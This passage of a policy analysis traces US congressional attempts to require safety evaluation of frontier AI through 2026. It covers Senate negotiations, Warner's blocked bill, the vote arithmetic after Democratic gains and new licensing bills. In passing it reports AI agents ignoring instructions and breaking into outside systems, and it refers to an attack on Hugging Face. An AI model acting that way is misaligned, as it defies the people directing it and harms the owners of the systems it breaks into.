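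Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers, the two committee chairs, tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. This time they had agreed on a text, which would have overridden most state privacy laws and let people sue companies that broke the federal one. Cruz opposed the right to sue. In June, the House committee's leaders removed protections against discrimination to win over House Republicans, and civil-rights groups withdrew their support. House Republican leaders still objected. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the markup on 27 June, minutes before it was to start.

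Disagreement over preemption and a few powerful lawmakers were enough to stop these bills, without a hostile president and before AI companies had set up super PACs. The 2022 vote is better evidence than anything in the AI debate that leaders can shelve a popular bill, because 53 members had publicly supported a finished text. But Pelosi shelved the bill over preemption, so the case supports both explanations and can't show how much each one mattered.

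The comparison with privacy law is limited because a privacy law would have affected almost every business with customers online, while an evaluation mandate would affect a handful of AI developers. Having fewer opponents should make a mandate easier to pass. But most voters have some experience of companies misusing their data, and very few have any experience of frontier AI testing.

### September 2026 and the Senate talks

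If Congress had failed to act only because members did not feel the danger, the events of September 2026 should have led it to act. Early that month, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products posed an existential risk. Reports also spread of AI agents ignoring instructions and breaking into outside systems. In their letter asking for a vote, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the threat to computer networks.

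Some members responded quickly. Solender counted several new bipartisan efforts within a week, including a House caucus on small AI businesses that planned to work on a federal framework. Ted Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a select committee on AI if they won the House.

The most important effort was already under way in the Senate, where Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk. According to Stan, Cruz had scheduled a committee markup on AI before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. By 10 September the negotiators seemed close to introducing a bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might do so as early as the following week.

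Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, set out the terms under discussion:

- **Duty of care.** Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).
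- **Power to block.** The government could stop the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- **Preemption.** States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as help with designing a nuclear or biological weapon.

Thune and Cruz were discussing the power to block releases while Trump was rejecting any guardrail except a strong president. Republican leaders in the Senate were evidently willing to consider stronger guardrails than the president was, at least in private. It is unclear whether they would have voted to grant that power, since the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

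The negotiators also had not settled who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had given the negotiators her views but was not one of them. She wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. She opposed a light-touch bill and would not accept preemption if the federal standard was too weak. After she made her concerns public on 9 September, Gold (2026) predicted a "rocky road" for the bill in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, though it was still the most likely AI bill to pass that year.

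Time was also short, as the House planned to meet for only one week before the election and the Senate for three. On 15 September Thune said he would see whether the bill "gets any traction". Cruz told Roll Call that his committee was working hard towards a possible markup, but that the question was whether the two parties could agree.

Cruz did not always wait for Cantwell's agreement. On 16 September his committee voted 18–10, with three Democrats in favour, to approve another of his bills despite her concerns, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). The bill would let people sue federal officials who pressure platforms to remove speech. Cantwell warned that it might expose an Energy Department employee to a lawsuit for asking a company to stop its model from explaining uranium enrichment, because no federal AI standard would cover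 the request. Cruz disagreed but promised to work on how the bill would apply to AI after it left the committee.

So the committee had time for a markup that week, and its rules did not give Cantwell a veto. Cruz could have tried to send an AI bill to the floor in the same way and continued negotiating there, but he had practical reasons not to. Republicans outnumbered Democrats on the committee by only 15 to 13, so one Republican defector could have produced a tie, which defeats a bill. One of the 15 was Marsha Blackburn, who had already broken a deal with him over state laws. On the floor, he would have needed at least seven votes from outside his party.

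The talks had stalled by the morning of 29 September, when Everett and Gold reported that both Cruz and Klobuchar had ruled out committee action before the election. The negotiators never published a text, so outsiders cannot tell whether testing, preemption or the power to block releases was the biggest obstacle.

Congress has moved faster after other shocks. Solender's examples include the 2022 gun safety law, which Biden signed about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Ten senators from each party had endorsed its outline, and Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, voted for it. In September 2026 alarm about AI was widespread, but most warnings were about harm that had not yet happened. No comparable group of senators had agreed on an outline, and the president was calling the danger a hoax.

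### Warner's request and Cruz's objection

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to bypass the talks. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reported that he had proposed compulsory government testing in July, in a plan that also made AI a theme of his re-election campaign. In September he turned to a shorter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) reported that he planned to ask for its passage on 24 September. He made the request five days later.

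The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. That access period was 15 days longer than the one in Trump's June order, and companies could not have refused. Developers would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

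Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible" and that every member he had spoken to wanted to act. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for record stock-market launches would put safety ahead of their share price. Cruz then objected, which was enough to block the bill. He gave several reasons:

- The bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, where he preferred a role for "independent judges".
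- A federal standard also had to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws.
- The United States was in an economic and ideological race with China.
- Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", and both parties should take part.

Cruz's complaint about haste was reasonable. The bill did not yet have a number, no committee had examined it, and it would have created a new regulator without a recorded vote. But he had cancelled a markup that summer, and his negotiations were closed to the public. His point about authority is also hard to reconcile with his helping to negotiate a bill that might let the government block a release. The difference may be who would decide, since independent judges outside the department could limit what a future Democratic administration did with that power.

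Warner's request is weak evidence about how many senators want a mandate, because a single objection blocks a unanimous consent request, and Warner must have known that Cruz was likely to object. But Cruz responded by publicly stating his conditions, which included preemption.

The talks had already stalled when the White House signed its accord with AI companies, so the accord can hardly have caused them to fail. Everett and Gold reported the standstill before dawn that day, hours before the executives had lunch with Trump. Cruz was also willing to oppose a fellow Republican. A day later he blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

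Two of Warner's other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the IRS, passed the Senate before senators left to campaign. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that he promised to keep pushing the AI bill.

### Which explanations the comparisons support

These comparisons support the preemption explanation most. Pelosi shelved a privacy bill because it would override California's law. Cantwell resisted overriding state law in 2026 because the federal standard might be too weak, and Cruz rejected Warner's bill partly because it had no override. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed without an override, and so did the 2025 defence bill, after House leaders gave up on adding the one Trump wanted. A frontier bill can lose support with or without preemption, which helps explain why both the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal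 bill stalled.

The number of committees matters less than who leads them. Cantwell stopped the 2022 privacy bill as a committee chair, and Cruz stopped Warner's bill with a power that any senator has. Voluntary testing also looks like a minor cause, because senators were discussing stronger federal powers in September than they had before the June order. Company pressure probably helps remove audits and limits on release from bills, but it did not stop the state laws from passing.

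It is harder to separate Trump's influence from what Republican leaders in Congress wanted anyway. Trump and the leaders agreed on the TAKE IT DOWN Act and on preemption, and no leader has had to vote on a mandate against his wishes. The only sign of a real difference between them is the Senate talks, which ended without a text. The comparisons also cannot show whether leaders blocked a mandate that most members supported or one that would have failed anyway, because no evaluation mandate has had a vote like the privacy bill's 53–2. A Congress with Democratic chairs while Trump is still in the White House would be a better test of both questions.

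## Whether Democratic majorities in 2027 would be enough

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Their majorities take over on 3 January 2027, and Trump remains president until January 2029. If Republican control of Congress was the main obstacle to an evaluation mandate, the mandate should pass in those two years.

By 4 December Democrats had won 260 House seats, at least 87 more than Republicans (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Two Louisiana seats were still open pending runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). The Senate count became final on 17 November, when the Associated Press called Alaska for Mary Peltola, giving Democrats a 56-44 majority (Thomas, 2026, *Mary Peltola projected to flip Alaska Senate seat, giving Democrats 56-44 majority*). That majority includes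 two independents, Angus King and Bernie Sanders. Democrats gained nine Senate seats, eight of them in states Trump carried in 2024 (Inquisitr, 2026, *Mary Peltola beats Dan Sullivan as Democrats clinch 56-44 Senate majority*).

### The vote arithmetic

The figures below assume that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats in 2027 | Republicans needed in 2027 | Republicans needed after the 2024 election |
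|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None | 3 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 | 13 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 | 75 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 20 |

If Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs, an override will take 28 House Republicans instead of 30. The Senate would still be harder, because an override there needs 11 Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators, while 30 is about a sixth of House Republicans. Every Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed. Outside the Beltway's *Democrats Win 56 Senate Seats* (2026) said John Fetterman of Pennsylvania might leave the party but would probably stay.

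The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) why large majorities often pass little. He imagined legislators lined up from most to least willing to accept change. A bill's supporters must win over the 60th senator in line to end a filibuster and the 67th to override a veto. In 2027 those two would be roughly the fourth and eleventh most willing Republicans.

Four Republican senators would give the bill's supporters the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, but that would be enough only if Trump were willing to sign the bill or let it become law unsigned. In that case, four Republicans would probably go along with him. If he vetoed it, supporters would need seven more senators to override the veto. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with 51 of their 56 votes, but doing so would gain them little on this subject while Trump is president.

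Josh Hawley would probably be one of the four, since he wrote a testing bill. But some other Republicans who might have cooperated are leaving. Thom Tillis, who was open to turning industry rules into law, is retiring. A Democrat, Troy Jackson, will take the Maine seat of Susan Collins, who co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium on state AI laws. Democrats therefore need fewer Republicans than before, but those who remain may be less willing to defy Trump.

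### What control of Congress changes

Hakeem Jeffries is due to become Speaker, and Democrats will chair every committee. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, is in line to replace Ted Cruz as chair. Cruz never held a markup on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The eleven AI bills that Saxena found in September waiting for a House vote will lapse in January, but Democratic leaders will be able to schedule votes on any that are reintroduced.

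House Democrats can also lose 42 of their own votes and still pass a bill. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups within a party "wield a lot of influence" when its majority is narrow. A few Democrats who disliked the penalties in a testing bill, or wanted it to override state laws, could no longer stop it in the House.

Committee chairs will also gain the power to subpoena companies and officials, which requires neither 60 votes nor Trump's signature. A committee could demand a developer's test results, or the testing framework that the White House agreed on with AI companies in August and refused to publish. This would give Congress some of the information a mandate would produce. But a subpoena cannot stop a release, and a company could delay complying for months by challenging it in court.

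The new Democratic majorities are divided over what an AI law should do. In 2026 Democrats disagreed about whether to override state laws, and their bills for the new Congress differ on whether the government or private verifiers should test the models. Some also want to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little human involvement. The House majority is large enough to pass a bill despite such disagreements, but in the Senate, supporters would need a fifth or sixth Republican if one or two Democrats defected.

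### AI in the contest between Schumer and Van Hollen

Chris Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership on 12 November and made AI one of his main issues. At a news conference a week later, he promised mandatory safeguards and liability for AI companies. He also wanted to change Senate procedures so that powerful companies could not stall bills indefinitely, according to *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026).

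John Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates the same day. His letter, published by his Senate office, called the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election and asked for a plan on AI from the first day. He wanted the plan to support outside evaluators and suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement.

Van Hollen replied that he would push for laws requiring independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, Giella reported. Schumer's spokesperson promised "comprehensive legislation" on the risks to national security, workers and consumers, while keeping the country at the forefront of innovation, but did not commit Schumer to compulsory testing. A comprehensive bill would also give more groups something to oppose than a bill about testing alone.

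Schumer won on 1 December. The ballot was secret, but *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) cites Senate sources who put the result at 38 to 12. The vote is poor evidence of how many Democratic senators want to require federal evaluation of advanced AI. Schumer and Van Hollen agree on most issues, and Schumer's allies stressed his campaign strategy and his experience of dealing with Trump, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Peter Welch of Vermont and Ed Markey of Massachusetts both said they had voted for Van Hollen, and neither mentioned AI in the explanations Lee quoted.

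Schumer did publicly promise during the contest to make AI a priority. He made a similar promise in 2023, then spent much of that Congress consulting experts. This time he will have five more seats than he had then, and detailed bills to choose from.

### Bills for the new Congress

Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a "major AI safety package", according to Targeted News Service. Under its licensing system, developers would need federal approval to release an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee it.

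The July FRONTIER Act would let a company release its model unless the government stepped in, while the MONITOR Act would make the company wait for government approval. Requiring approval would give officials a chance to catch a danger before the public is exposed to it, but a slow or understaffed regulator would delay safe models. Critics who object to delays because of China would have a stronger case against the MONITOR Act than against annual audits.

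In September Schiff argued that Congress had already failed to act on social media and online foreign interference, and had left technology companies to regulate themselves. He favoured company monitors, and the draft closest to that idea is the SAFE AI Act, from Don Beyer of Virginia, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy of Utah.

The SAFE AI Act is the broadest of the new proposals. Government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally, so they could find a dangerous ability months before a public release. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI's powers to limit capability growth and require human oversight would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties, which could cover cases like the attack on Hugging Face.

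The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the duties in the Act would start 18 months later. If Trump signed it at the end of June 2027, those duties would begin at the end of December 2028, about three weeks before he left office. His officials would write most of the rules, and the next administration would enforce them. Democrats who distrust this administration might fear weak rules, while Republicans might fear how a Democratic president would use the powers.

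None of the new bills yet has the support it would need in the Senate. Hashim and colleagues found that the SAFE AI Act was the only bipartisan bill of the three, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Trahan said she was still talking to Jay Obernolte about her revised FRONTIER Act, but he had not signed on to it.

The Democratic victory may therefore have made a bipartisan deal harder in one respect. Now that Democrats control the agenda, they have less reason to give up state laws, and none of their three new bills would override them. But they still need support from Republicans who want those laws overridden. One possible compromise, included in the Senate draft that Stan described in September, is to pair federal power to block unsafe models with preemption of state laws. A standard as strict as the MONITOR Act's might make Cantwell more willing to accept this, but Cruz less willing.

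### The lame-duck session

By 5 December, members had introduced new bills in the lame-duck session, but Congress had not passed an evaluation requirement. The parties' incentives were roughly the reverse of those in 2024. Republicans who wanted to override state laws had reason to make a deal before they lost control of the floor. Democrats could expect better terms in January and could filibuster any bill they disliked until then.

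The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act seem to have been preparing for 2027. They introduced the bills with only a month left, which gave committees little time to examine them.

The annual defence bill was the most practical way to pass AI legislation in December. But Republican leaders still controlled both chambers, and Cruz, who had blocked Mark Warner's testing bill in September, could expect a say over any AI measure in his committee's area. A measure overriding state laws would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate, as it had a year earlier. Neither an evaluation mandate nor preemption could pass on one party's votes, and combining them would have required the agreement that the Senate talks had failed to reach.

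Members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that week about the alleged diversion of his company's chips to China. Hashim and colleagues expected many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats took over. The hearings showed that Republicans were willing to confront an AI company over China, but that is a much smaller step than voting to have American models tested.

### Whether Trump would sign a mandate

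The best reason to think Trump might accept a mandate is that his administration already does some of what a mandate would require. It has tested models by agreement, and in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Trump might not object to a clearer legal basis for a power he already uses.

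But a statute would also limit Trump. Companies could enforce its procedures in court, and it would bind his officials even when they wanted to let a company proceed. His June order expressly ruled out a compulsory licence. On 3 December, the day Schiff announced his bill, Trump was still asking more of AI companies without asking Congress for a law. His administration that day set deadlines for them to hire outside auditors under the September accord, which has no legal force.

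If Trump vetoed a mandate, his party would probably stand by him. In January 2026 the House failed to override his vetoes of two minor bills, about a Colorado water pipeline and a Florida tribe's land, even though both had passed Congress without opposition. Congress overrode only one of his ten first-term vetoes, in January 2021, on a defence act that included instructions to NIST on AI risk. Trump had vetoed that act for other reasons, but Democrats could try putting a mandate into a defence bill too. They would still need Republican support to keep it there, and Trump's supporters could remove one provision more easily than they could reject the whole bill.

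Democrats might also prefer a strict bill that Trump vetoes to a weaker one he signs, since AI safety is likely to feature in the 2028 campaign. Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty, in *The Politics of Blame* (2001), argued that Congress sometimes sends a president a bill it expects him to veto, to make him look extreme to voters. They found that presidents' approval ratings tended to fall after they vetoed major bills.

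Trahan has argued against waiting until 2028 to give voters the AI guardrails they want. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has told his party it needs to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. If members like these lead the negotiations, a narrow testing bill has some chance of getting four Republican votes in the Senate. A bill designed mainly for the campaign would probably pass the House and fail in the Senate, but it would put every member's position on record.
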